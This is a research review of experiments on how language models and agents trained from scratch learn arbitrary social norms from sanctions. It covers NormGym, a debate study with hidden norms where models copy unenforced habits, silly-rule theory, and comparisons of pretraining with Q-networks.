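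The models inferred too many rules. When Li and colleagues split the final beliefs into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. These extra rules were most often about areas to avoid. In one run, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several places to keep out of.

Errors like these barely affect joint success, because an agent that needlessly avoids half the café can still get the full score if it finishes in time. But in a care home, a robot that wrongly inferred a ban on crossing the common room could be a nuisance.

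Besides the form of a rule, a learner needs to know what a sanction means. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as information from other people that makes a previously more likely action less likely than the alternative. On this account, a sanction works mainly by showing everyone who sees or hears of it what the group expects. Which signals count as disapproval is also a convention, so learners have to learn it. In *NormGym*, the instructions explained the red cross, so the models needed no prior knowledge of it. In *SCENE*, models had to recognise disapproval without such an explanation, and mockery may have been harder to recognise than a plain objection.

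The *NormGym* models knew that a red cross meant disapproval, but they still did not learn much from crosses on other agents. People seem to connect conformity and approval very early. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) found that 11-month-old infants' pupil responses indicated surprise when a group disapproved of someone who had behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who had not. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes one proposed explanation, an innate mechanism that detects signs of a norm and infers its content, with biases that make some norms easier to learn than others. Whether or not people are born with such a mechanism, a language model would have to acquire something similar from its training.

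### Why groups have silly rules

Rules with no apparent purpose are worth testing agents on because, as Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, such rules are common and groups have good reason to enforce them. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, though people may care deeply about silly rules.

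The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A robot that learned to make arrows by watching them, but kept only the steps that helped an arrow fly, would break the group's norms. One man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

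Silly rules are useful, on this argument, because they show whether people still enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a group in which membership is worthwhile only if more than half of bystanders punish violations. Each member estimates the share of punishers as

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count the punishers and non-punishers met so far, plus starting values that represent earlier experience. A member with long experience might start at 30 and 20, an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 59%. After an upheaval, such as the arrival of many strangers, the starting values might be 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but one non-punisher now takes it down to 40%, and the member may leave a group that was working well.

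An encounter over a silly rule puts little at stake and reveals just as much about the bystander. One set of simulations covered groups that had suffered such an upheaval but still had 60% punishers. When silly rules governed 90% of encounters, about three quarters of these groups survived for 250 time steps. They kept an average of 50 of their 100 members, while groups with few silly rules lost most of theirs. If the true share of punishers had fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with few, which was better for the members. Both results depend on enforcement being a small burden. When members were already confident about one another, silly rules only made them worse off.

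Everybody in this model knows the rules from the start, so it explains why arbitrary norms might last but not how a newcomer learns them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, came closer to that question by studying berry-gathering agents that began with random weights. One of 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, but the harm appeared only 100 steps later, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. A taboo on the poisonous kind helped. Any agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, who could then earn points by punishing the offender.

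Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and left them better off in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), a later paper by much the same group, argues that enforcing a rule is a skill and that the silly rule gave the agents more practice at it. The agents therefore carried over a general ability to deal with rules from the harmless berry to the poisonous one. Language models might have gained a similar ability from reading about many dress codes and table manners, but the colour change spared the agents the step that the *NormGym* models found hardest, which was working out which behaviour the group was punishing.

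A good prior should also distinguish important rules from silly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a learner that ignores this distinction will expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place. Important rules should differ only where circumstances differ, while silly ones can differ for no reason. A robot that moves to a new care home should therefore be fairly confident that it mustn't block the fire exit, but uncertain about which way the snack queue bends.

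The same learner will also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important. This does little harm on an ordinary day, but when a fire alarm goes off and the robot can't follow every rule, it should drop the rule about the queue's shape first.

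## Experiments on telling enforced norms from personal habits

People in a group do many things that nobody requires of them. Suppose staff in the care home must ring a bell before serving snacks, and the residents complain if someone forgets. One nurse also hums while serving, and another always starts at the window. A robot that copies all three behaviours will draw no complaints, but it won't have learned which one is required. When Wynn and colleagues gave language models a similar problem in *Reading the Room*, the models copied the habits along with the norm. A smaller test in *NormGym* had a better result, and the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

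### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, join two GPT-5 Nano agents in debating 50 difficult exam questions. Each agent answered a question, then revised its answer over three rounds after reading the others' reasoning. The GPT-5 Nano agents, the group's established members, shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message obeyed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." Their reasoning made the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it could benefit from learning the norm. At first it only watched the members' discussions, but it soon took part more and more often.

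The researchers adapted 38 of the 48 norms from a test of how well models follow instructions. These norms include adding a check mark, using the word "true" exactly twice, and staying under 30 words. The other ten involve invented words. For example, members of one group write "plok" instead of "therefore", and members of another begin every message with "gramblix".

As a baseline, the researchers gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies. The newcomer's accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 0.3. It seldom followed the norm, even with Claude Sonnet.

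Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a separate component for learning norms. However, the baseline newcomer also had less helpful instructions, which did not mention a norm and directed it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. It could reasonably respond to silence by being friendlier or explaining its answer better. The instructions for the added components either called for messages that matched the members' style or stated that the group had a hidden norm. Telling the baseline newcomer that a hidden norm existed would show how much of the later improvement came from the components.

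### Four components for learning the norm

Each component edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it, using GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B.

In *Direct Edit*, the model receives transcripts of the members' conversations and is asked to make the draft consistent with them, without having to state a rule.

*Infer + Edit* asks the model first to summarise what the members expect in a sentence or two, and then to edit the draft to fit that summary. TidyBot used much the same two steps to work out where people keep their clothes.

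*Theory of Mind* records what the newcomer believes about the norm and what it is still unsure of. It also estimates what each member believes and how strongly that member teaches or enforces the norm. The model combines these estimates into a new hypothesis, which guides the next edit.

*Contrastive* compares the members' messages with the newcomer's messages that the members refused to answer. It searches for the simplest rule that explains the difference and revises this rule as more evidence comes in.

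Direct Edit did best, producing messages that followed the norm 61.4% of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, scoring 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B. A wrong summary makes every edit based on it wrong, so poor summarising by the model harms this component most. Theory of Mind did especially well on norms about symbols. Contrastive learned some word substitutions and conversational rules very well, but scored zero on many other norms.

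Some of those zeros may come from the component's instructions, which told the model to write plain text with no special characters. With Qwen3 8B, Contrastive followed a norm of including an asterisk 79.2% of the time, but never followed a norm of including a star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that patterns from training, or the way models divide text into units, could explain such differences. The instruction is a simpler explanation, since a model that obeyed it could type an asterisk but not an emoji. The researchers acknowledge a similar flaw in the instructions for Theory of Mind, which told the model to ignore differences in length even though some of the norms were about length.

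More elaborate reasoning about the members hardly helped. On six varied norms, Theory of Mind with Qwen3 8B had a success rate of 20.0%, which rose to 21.1% when the researchers added estimates of what the members thought of the newcomer.

The type of norm mattered more.

| What the norm required | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| A symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 60.8% |
| An invented word, or a set opening or ending | About 45% |
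| At least a certain number of something | 41.8% |
| Control over the whole message, such as its length | 31.7% |
| An invented word in place of a real one | 30.1% |
| An exact number of something | 17.2% |

The order of these types is probably more reliable than the percentages. For example, the paper's text gives a rate of 79.0% for including a check mark, but its table of individual norms gives 54.5%.

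The rates also combine the difficulty of working out the norm with the difficulty of following it. Models wrote "drendal" in place of "and" only 15.2% of the time, but a model that knew this rule could still break it by writing "and" once in a long message. Telling the components the norm, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol in *NormGym*, would separate the two difficulties.

### Copying habits along with the norm

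In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. The norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also wrote in lower case and another used exclamation marks everywhere. The newcomer could get an answer without copying these habits.

The components copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the norm more often also copied more habits. In many cases they copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which take sanctions into account, copied habits somewhat less but did not solve the problem.

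The components' written descriptions of the norm show that at least some of this copying came from mistaken beliefs. In one group, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' habits were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Theory of Mind's description listed all four as required in every message and included made-up uses, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another group, Contrastive missed the norm of including a star and described the habit of writing "velmish" as the norm.

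Copying everything also prevents the newcomer from discovering its mistake. Suppose it knows that exactly one of those four features is the norm, and it sends a message containing all four. The members will answer no matter which feature is the norm, so their answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the newcomer learns nothing from it. If the newcomer included only two of the features, whether the members answered would rule out two candidates, and one more message would identify the norm. Wynn and colleagues similarly propose that future components check whether the group would have sanctioned a message without a particular feature.

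The newcomer could also have learned from the members, because those without a given habit still took part in the discussion as usual. But comparing members' messages with refused ones, as Contrastive does, will make the habits look like requirements along with the norm if the refused messages show neither.

The results for Direct Edit are harder to interpret as a failure, because its instructions asked for a draft consistent with the members' communication patterns, which included the habits. The measure could also overcount copying, since it counted any message that contained at least one of the habits, and some habits, such as using the word "side" at least once, can occur by accident. Comparing these rates with how often the same features appear when no member has the habit would show how much of the copying was real.

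### When copying is costly

Copying an unnecessary star takes almost no effort and may be a sensible precaution for a newcomer that isn't sure of the rule. The researchers therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that took many more words, such as writing a fourteen-line Shakespearean sonnet before answering or beginning with a timeline of at least six dated entries. Both the newcomer and its component had been told the limit, so a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm.

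Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of component and model. Both fell by more than 50% with every component for Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model in the earlier tests.

Wynn and colleagues infer from these falls that the models went on copying, which is the most likely explanation. But the habits could have done harm in other ways. For example, a smiley face is harder to notice in a message that opens with a sonnet. Some of these habits, such as setting out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps, also look useful for an exam question. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's messages would give more direct evidence of copying.

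### How children copy

People often copy unnecessary actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers first observed it in three- and four-year-olds, who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and copied actions that had no visible connection with getting it. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out such actions once they recognise them as irrelevant. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

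Children often seem to copy unnecessary actions because they take them to be norms. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Rationality of (Over)Imitation*, describe experiments in which a puppet takes a turn after the child. If the puppet leaves out the unnecessary action, children frequently tell it that it has made a mistake. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and they rated it as more irrational than the other children did, so confusion about what the action achieves does not fully explain the copying.

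Copying before understanding can be a good way to learn arbitrary norms, such as clinking glasses. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports some theorists' view that such copying lets children quickly pick up conventions and rituals that they could hardly discover by practising alone.

Wynn and colleagues emphasise that children copy more selectively than the models. They cite research showing that children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside or when there is another explanation for the action. The models' copying instead rose with their ability to follow the norm. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) had earlier contrasted models' mapping of one pattern onto another with human imitation, which depends on understanding goals and causes. It left open whether large models would also imitate selectively.

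But when an adult presents a particular way of doing something as the point of the exercise, children may copy it faithfully even if they lose rewards by doing so. The experiments with children usually involve a physical task and no sanctions, whereas the models had to find out which of several equally pointless features the group enforced. Nobody has shown that children would do well in the debate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

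### Patterns that models already write

Wynn and colleagues suggest that the components may depend more on which patterns fit templates the model already writes fluently than on what a group enforces. If so, pretraining would affect the results even though the norms are arbitrary, and the prior would be a tendency to act in certain ways, as in the LINVIT algorithm. For example, a chat model may often add an emoji to its answers but never replaces every "and" with "drendal".

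Some of the results fit this account. On average, models followed the norm 65.8% of the time when messages had to have at least three paragraphs, but 15.4% of the time when they had to stay under 30 words. In the group chats that Jacniacki and Bilski studied, models complied 91.3% of the time when the group wanted full answers and 81.7% when it wanted short ones. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute such differences partly to the models' default style overriding the local norm.

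Pretrained knowledge explains other results less well. A chat model can easily restate a question before answering it, or use a phrase such as "refers to", yet the rates for these two norms were only 14.2% and 13.6%. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but the same norm with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Both words are invented, so pretraining can hardly have made either a familiar opening. What the model happened to see in each run may have mattered more, as the researchers also suggest.

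Measuring how often each model produces each pattern without examples could test this idea. If the account is right, these frequencies should predict which norms the model follows and which habits it copies.

### A better result in NormGym

Li and colleagues ran a similar check in their simulated café. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed with complete success in all its tests, and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. For norms about how or when to move, the habit was leaving by the same door. For norms about access or sharing, it was waiting one turn after every step.

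GPT-5.6 Sol still achieved 100% joint success on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade using a particular door. The habit clearly affected what it learned in one of these cases, where it took the agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation does not generally explain the model's success. This seems right, but joint success does not measure whether the model also copied the habits, since an agent that waited after every step could still get a perfect score. Even without planted habits, only 34% of the separate rules in GPT-5.6 Sol's final beliefs were correct or partly correct.

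The selection of norms also makes the two failures harder to interpret. Li and colleagues chose norms the model had learned with perfect scores, so it might have done worse on some of them in a second attempt at learning even without the habits. Repeating the eight norms without the habits would show how much of the decline the habits caused.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5.6 Sol is probably much more capable than the models in the debate components, so it may be better at working out which behaviour a sanction is for. But among the debate models, those that followed the norm more often also copied more habits. If greater ability is the explanation, this trend must reverse somewhere between Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Sol.

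The form of the sanctions probably matters a lot too. In the café, the newcomer gets feedback on every move, so two steps in a row without a red cross are good evidence that pausing is optional. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message of up to 200 words, and a helpful reply counts as approval of the whole message, including any habits in it. The models in Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats also backed down more often after a direct objection than after mockery, which suggests that clear sanctions are easier for models to use.

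Habits may also have been easier to tell from norms in the café because they came from a different family of rules. An agent working out which door to use has little reason to confuse that with when to pause. In the debate, the norms and the first set of habits came from the same list, so a model might have to separate a lightning bolt from a star. On the other hand, all the other agents in the café shared the habit, which should have made it look more like a norm, while each debate habit belonged to an individual member.

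The two results may not conflict, since one experiment counted copied habits and the other measured joint success. A robot that rang the bell, hummed and started at the window would do badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second. Putting GPT-5.6 Sol into the debate and counting the habits it copied would test whether a stronger model is more selective. A second set of debates, in which the members point out what was wrong with each message they refuse, would then show how much clearer sanctions help.

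## Comparisons with agents trained from scratch

Li and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights on the same 50 arbitrary norms in their simulated café. The best network had a million steps to learn each norm, and it achieved joint success in 12.7% of tests in the café and 2.0% in other layouts. Claude Opus 5 had 200 steps and achieved 55.3% and 51.3%. Knowledge of norms probably explains only a small part of this gap.

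### What a million steps taught the Q-network

Li and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it is now in, and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent starts by acting at random, and the share of random actions falls to 5% over the first 300,000 steps.

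The agent had the same rewards and penalties as the language models, including a loss of 0.1 points per step and 5 per collision. Nobody told it that there was a norm, so it had to learn from the penalties. If it lost 20 points for leaving by the bottom door, its estimate of that move's value would fall. The researchers trained a new network for every norm, so nothing one network learned about doors could carry over to another.

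The agents trained from scratch used either a simple network or a convolutional one, which detects local patterns on the map. Each network was trained both with and without the penalties for violations and collisions. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Penalties in training | Goals reached, café | Joint success, café | Goals reached, other layouts | Joint success, other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
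| Simple | Yes | 10.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Simple | No | 100.0 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 4.0 |

Without penalties, the simple network completed every task in the café, so it could learn the tasks, at least in the layout it had trained on. With penalties, both networks mostly stopped trying. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they waited on every step. An agent that waits through a whole 200-step training episode loses 20 points, the same as for one violation, so waiting may well be the best strategy for an agent that can't tell which moves break the norm.

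The networks trained without penalties sometimes achieved joint success, even though their training gave them no incentive to comply with the norms. Adding the penalties raised the number of successes in the café from 10 to 12 out of 150 for the simple network, and from 13 to 19 for the convolutional one. So the networks seem to have learned very little about the norms in a million steps. Most of their successes were on access norms, which depend only on where an agent goes, and they had none on norms about queueing or how and when to move.

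The researchers also tried rewarding the networks for each step towards the goal. This got the agents moving again and raised the share of goals reached in the café to 39.0% and 54.7%, but joint success was still only 8.7% and 7.3% because the agents had not learned where they were allowed to go.

The advantage over the Q-networks was limited to large, recent language models. The best of the small open models, Ministral-3-8B, achieved joint success in 3.3% of café tests, less than either Q-network. In the other layouts it scored 4.0%, twice as much as the networks trained with penalties, but the difference was only three tests.

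### Learning from everybody's sanctions

The language models in the café learned little from violations by others. An earlier paper, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), describes agents that start from random weights and learn from this same evidence.

Each agent has a classifier, a network that takes an image of another agent and predicts whether the group would punish it. The classifier learns from every occasion when any agent could have zapped another, whether or not it did. An agent gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and gets a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. This encourages agents to punish what the rest of the group punishes.

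In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a colour grow faster the more of them there are, so the group benefits from planting only one colour. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with classifiers concentrated more on a single colour than groups without them, and earned more. Some groups with classifiers settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the classifiers had reinforced whatever pattern of punishment happened to appear early on.

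Most of the learning took about 100 million steps. That can't be compared directly with the 200 steps in the café, because these agents had to learn from images how to see, move and eat while they were learning whom to punish. They also had no established norm to learn. They all started at the same time and had to create one, whereas a newcomer to a group that already planted only red berries would have seen a more consistent pattern.

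Still, the experiment shows that a network with no knowledge from text can learn from sanctions on others if its designers give it a suitable mechanism. The designers also made it easy to tell what a sanction was for. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so a single image showed what it had been doing. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, the group did better than one without classifiers but worse than one with public sanctions.

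Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. In a second game, where they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that punishment had suppressed the bad behaviour, so the classifiers no longer received examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval. A care robot that kept learning only from recent rebukes might have the same problem with a rule that everybody follows.

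### The Bayesian learner's speed and errors

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner was much faster and learned most of five norms within 300 steps. They measured its recall, the share of the real norms that it believed with at least 95% confidence, and its precision, the share of its believed norms that were real. With five norms in force, the averages over 13 runs were as follows.

| Steps | Recall | Precision |
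|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The learner kept finding real norms, but it picked up false ones faster. With five norms in force, a recall of 83% means that it found about four of them, and a precision of 32% implies that it inferred about 13 in total, nine of them false. With only one norm in force, recall was 57% and precision 6%, which also implies about nine false norms. The same rough calculation gives eleven or twelve false norms when two, three or four were in force. The number of false norms therefore seems to have depended little on the number of real ones.

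This makes sense given where the false norms came from. Some came from coincidences in the environment, such as the supposed ban on moving when the river is very dirty. Others came from near-duplicates in the list of candidates, which the learner could not tell apart because it updated each one separately. For each of three roles, the list contains an obligation to clean the river at each of seven levels of dirt. A cleaner who always starts at 30% also complies with the rules that set the level at 35% or 40%.

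False norms of this second kind may do little harm. An agent that believes both the 30% rule and the 40% rule will clean the river at the right time. The ban on moving is more serious because it could leave the agent stuck. A language model's prior might prevent that error, but it is unlikely to help the learner work out whether this group starts cleaning at 30% or 35%.

The speed of learning also depended on how often others displayed a norm. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone followed it all the time. Obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice could learn a role's obligations only from agents in that role, and sometimes only one agent had it. The agents also kept changing which uncertain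 norms they acted on, so they often gave up on an obligation halfway. A robot could have similar trouble learning a duty that only the night nurse performs.

### Degrees of "from scratch"

The Bayesian learner needed 300 steps where earlier agents needed millions, partly because its designers gave it a list of candidate norms and a planner. Agents that start with random weights can also have a lot of help.

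*ZeroHero* (2026) trains agents with up to 50 million parameters from random weights. The agents first imitate a larger language model's successful runs, then practise in the same environment, learning from rewards and using the larger model's responses to guide the language they produce. They have no general pretraining on text, but they acquire some of the larger model's knowledge indirectly. For example, if the larger model waits its turn in a queue, an agent that imitates it may learn to do so too.

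| Agent | What it had at the start | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network in the café | Random weights; a symbolic map, the distance to its goal and a list of possible moves | 1 million steps per norm |
| Public-sanctions agent | Random weights; a classifier to train, a motive to punish as the group does, and labels for sanctions | About 100 million steps for most of the learning |
| Bayesian learner | 68 candidate norms, a planner, and the assumption that others share norms | 300 steps |
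| *ZeroHero* agent | Random weights; recordings of a larger model's successes | Imitation, then practice |

"From scratch" usually means only that a network's weights started out random. Its designers may still have built in knowledge of the problem. The Bayesian learner had the strongest assumptions about norms and needed the least experience, but its designers wrote those assumptions by hand, so this result doesn't show that text is the best source of them.

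### The same network with and without pretraining

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining tests how agents learn tasks rather than norms. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) compares training one language-model architecture with and without its pretrained weights. The environment, BabyAI-Text, simulates a room that the agent knows only through written descriptions, such as that it sees a yellow box two steps to the left and one step forward. The agent has six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". Its goals include going to an object, putting one object next to another, and unlocking a door.

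The model was Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters. The pretrained version scores each command by how likely the command is as a continuation of the prompt. For a command $a$ made up of the word pieces $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and a prompt $p$, the score is

$$P(a\mid p)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(w_j\mid p,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

The agent turns these scores into probabilities over the six commands and samples one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights, making successful commands more likely. Pretraining thus gives the agent its initial policy, much as the language model does in LINVIT.

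The pretrained version, with 780 million parameters, reached a success rate of 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same model without pretrained weights was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. A conventional text-playing agent with about a million parameters was also below 20%, so the larger size did not help without pretraining. Size mattered among the pretrained versions, since one with 80 million parameters learned much more slowly and ended up worse.

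The two versions of Flan-T5 differed in more than pretraining. The one without pretraining kept the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, so it still had a little knowledge from text. It also had a new output layer with one output per command, because scoring the commands as text had failed without pretraining. The published success rates also give more weight to easy tasks, which finish sooner and so appear more often in the average. After training, the pretrained model could reliably go to objects and pick them up, but it could not reliably unlock doors.

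Part of the advantage must come from being able to read, because the model without pretraining had to learn the language of the descriptions at the same time as the tasks. Carta and colleagues also report results for an agent that received the room as a grid of symbols instead of descriptions. It reached almost 40% after 1.5 million steps, about twice as much as the models without pretraining but less than half as much as the pretrained one. This suggests that pretraining contributed something beyond reading ability, although the symbolic agent also had a different architecture.

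Some of that contribution was probably knowledge of what commands are for. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" to a navigation task didn't slow the pretrained model's learning, but it did slow the others'. Invented objects such as a "faze dax" lowered the pretrained model's success by only 13%, but replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%. Much of what the model had learned was tied to the exact wording of the commands, even though it presumably knew from pretraining that the phrases meant the same thing.

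A pretrained model can also perform worse than an agent trained from scratch. Carta and colleagues cite an earlier test, ScienceWorld, in which language models trained only to imitate expert runs did worse than a much smaller Q-network that began with random weights and learned by acting. Background knowledge apparently did not make up for the lack of practice in that environment.

### Is the comparison fair?

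Comparing 200 steps with a million leaves out everything the language model read beforehand. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the comparison is for. A care home that buys a robot does not need it pretrained again for each new rule. The home cares how many mistakes the robot makes around residents, and it would not tolerate a learner that has to break a rule repeatedly before avoiding it. But leaving out pretraining is misleading if the goal is to find out which method learns more from the same amount of experience. Adding pretraining and steps into a single total would not be very meaningful either, because there is no obvious way to convert between reading a novel and walking around a café.

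The agents also differ greatly in size. Judging by their layers, the simple Q-network in the café has about 40,000 parameters and the convolutional one about 1.4 million, while even Ministral-3-8B has 8 billion. The BabyAI-Text result suggests that making the networks larger would not have closed the performance gap. Ministral's poor results suggest that size and pretraining together are not enough either.

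In some ways, the Q-network's input was easier to use. It received the other agents' positions and the marks of their violations as numbers, whereas the language models had to find the red crosses in a picture. But the language models were instructed to infer a norm, while the Q-network had to learn from its rewards that there was a norm to infer.

The Q-network also lacked information that some norms require. It had almost no memory, while each language model had access to its last ten steps and its own written reasoning, which matters for rules such as visiting a marked zone before sitting down. The paper's list of the network's inputs includes the other agents' shirt colours but not the learner's own, and six of the norms assign doors or seats by colour. If the list is complete, the network could have followed those six only by luck, however long it trained. They account for 18 of the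 150 café tests, so adding the learner's shirt colour would not have brought the network close to Opus 5. However, the network's score on allocation norms is not a fair measure of learning from scratch.

A more serious problem is that each Q-network was trained on a single norm, so it couldn't learn how norms work in general, as a language model may have done from text. A better comparison would start with a network that has a memory and random weights, train it on many norms in succession, and then give it 200 steps to learn a new one. Li and colleagues divided their norms this way when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, but that model was already pretrained. If a network without pretraining learned new norms quickly after training on 33 others, this would support the view that agents can acquire normative competence through interaction.

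Even with a stronger agent for comparison, the café could not show how much a language model gains from knowing human norms, because the norms there are arbitrary. Opus 5's advantage must come mostly from other things it gained in pretraining and post-training, such as following instructions, keeping track of positions, forming hypotheses and knowing what kinds of rules groups tend to have. Only the last of these is knowledge about norms. The comparison is good evidence that a large language model is a better starting point than random weights, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model's prior over particular norms reduces the number of examples it needs.

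### Separating knowledge of norms from general ability

An experiment could separate the two by testing pretrained agents and agents trained from scratch on both familiar and arbitrary norms. Each familiar norm should be paired with an arbitrary one that has the same structure. For example, the familiar norm might be to queue in a straight line away from the counter, and the arbitrary one to queue in a line that bends left after one step. Every agent would receive the same evidence, and the researchers would count how many examples each agent needed to reach a fixed rate of joint success.

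Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent trained from scratch needs 10,000 examples to learn either a familiar norm or an arbitrary one, while a pretrained agent needs 5 for the familiar norm and 50 for the arbitrary one. Pretraining then reduces the examples needed by a factor of 2,000 for the familiar norm and 200 for the arbitrary one. General ability should help about equally with both, so the tenfold difference would be a fair estimate of what the model gains from already knowing the familiar norm.

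Agents trained from scratch test whether the two norms are equally hard to learn without pretraining. If they are, these agents cancel out of the calculation. If the agents needed 10,000 examples for the straight queue and 20,000 for the bent one, half of the apparent benefit of familiarity would disappear, because the bent queue would be harder to learn regardless of pretraining. The agents must be able to learn both norms eventually, which the Q-networks in the café could not do. If agents score zero on both queues, their scores don't show which queue is harder.

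An untrained language model would also have to learn to read before it could take part. Pretraining a second model on text with descriptions of norms removed would avoid this problem, since both models could read and plan but only one would have read about norms such as queuing. This would be expensive and imperfect, because norms appear throughout ordinary writing. Removing only the passages about a few chosen norms would be more practical, and would still test whether reading about those norms made them faster to learn.

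No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all four combinations of familiar or arbitrary norms with pretrained or untrained agents. Wynn and colleagues used only arbitrary norms and pretrained agents. Li and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained agents, but only on arbitrary norms. *NormAct* tested familiar norms, but only with pretrained models. The easiest way to fill part of the gap would be to add fifty familiar norms to the café, each matched to one of the existing arbitrary ones, since the tests and the Q-network's training program already exist.

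## Tests of whether models notice that a local rule departs from the general one

Staff in most care homes knock before they enter a resident's room. Suppose a robot moves to a home where the doors stand open all day and the residents find knocking fussy. If it keeps knocking, it may not have noticed that this home is different, or it may have noticed and knocked out of habit. If it stops, it seems to have learned the local rule, but it may then enter rooms in other homes without knocking.

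Researchers can't distinguish these cases by watching the robot in one home. They also need to ask it what the local rule is and observe it in a similar place where the general norm still holds.

| What happened | Can it state the local rule? | Does it follow the rule here? | Does it knock in the next home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed the difference | No | No | Yes |
| It noticed but acted on habit | Yes | No | Yes |
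| It noticed but applied the rule too widely | Yes | Yes | No |
| It noticed and rightly declined | Yes | No | Yes |
| It learned the rule and where it applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot that follows the general rule instead of the local one may be acting out of habit or refusing for good reason. For example, if staff have stopped checking residents' names before handing out medicine, a robot is right to keep checking. Its stated reasons may help explain its behaviour, but a better test is to give it an equally unusual but harmless rule, which a robot acting out of habit will also break.

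Most experiments take only one or two of these measurements. *NormGym* recorded stated beliefs as well as actions, so Li and colleagues could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol still believed its mistaken rule after 173 contrary moves.

### Examples that contradict the meaning of a word

Swapping the labels in a classification task sets a model's prior knowledge against local evidence. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each of two classes, such as favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones labelled "positive", then asked them to label a new review. The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

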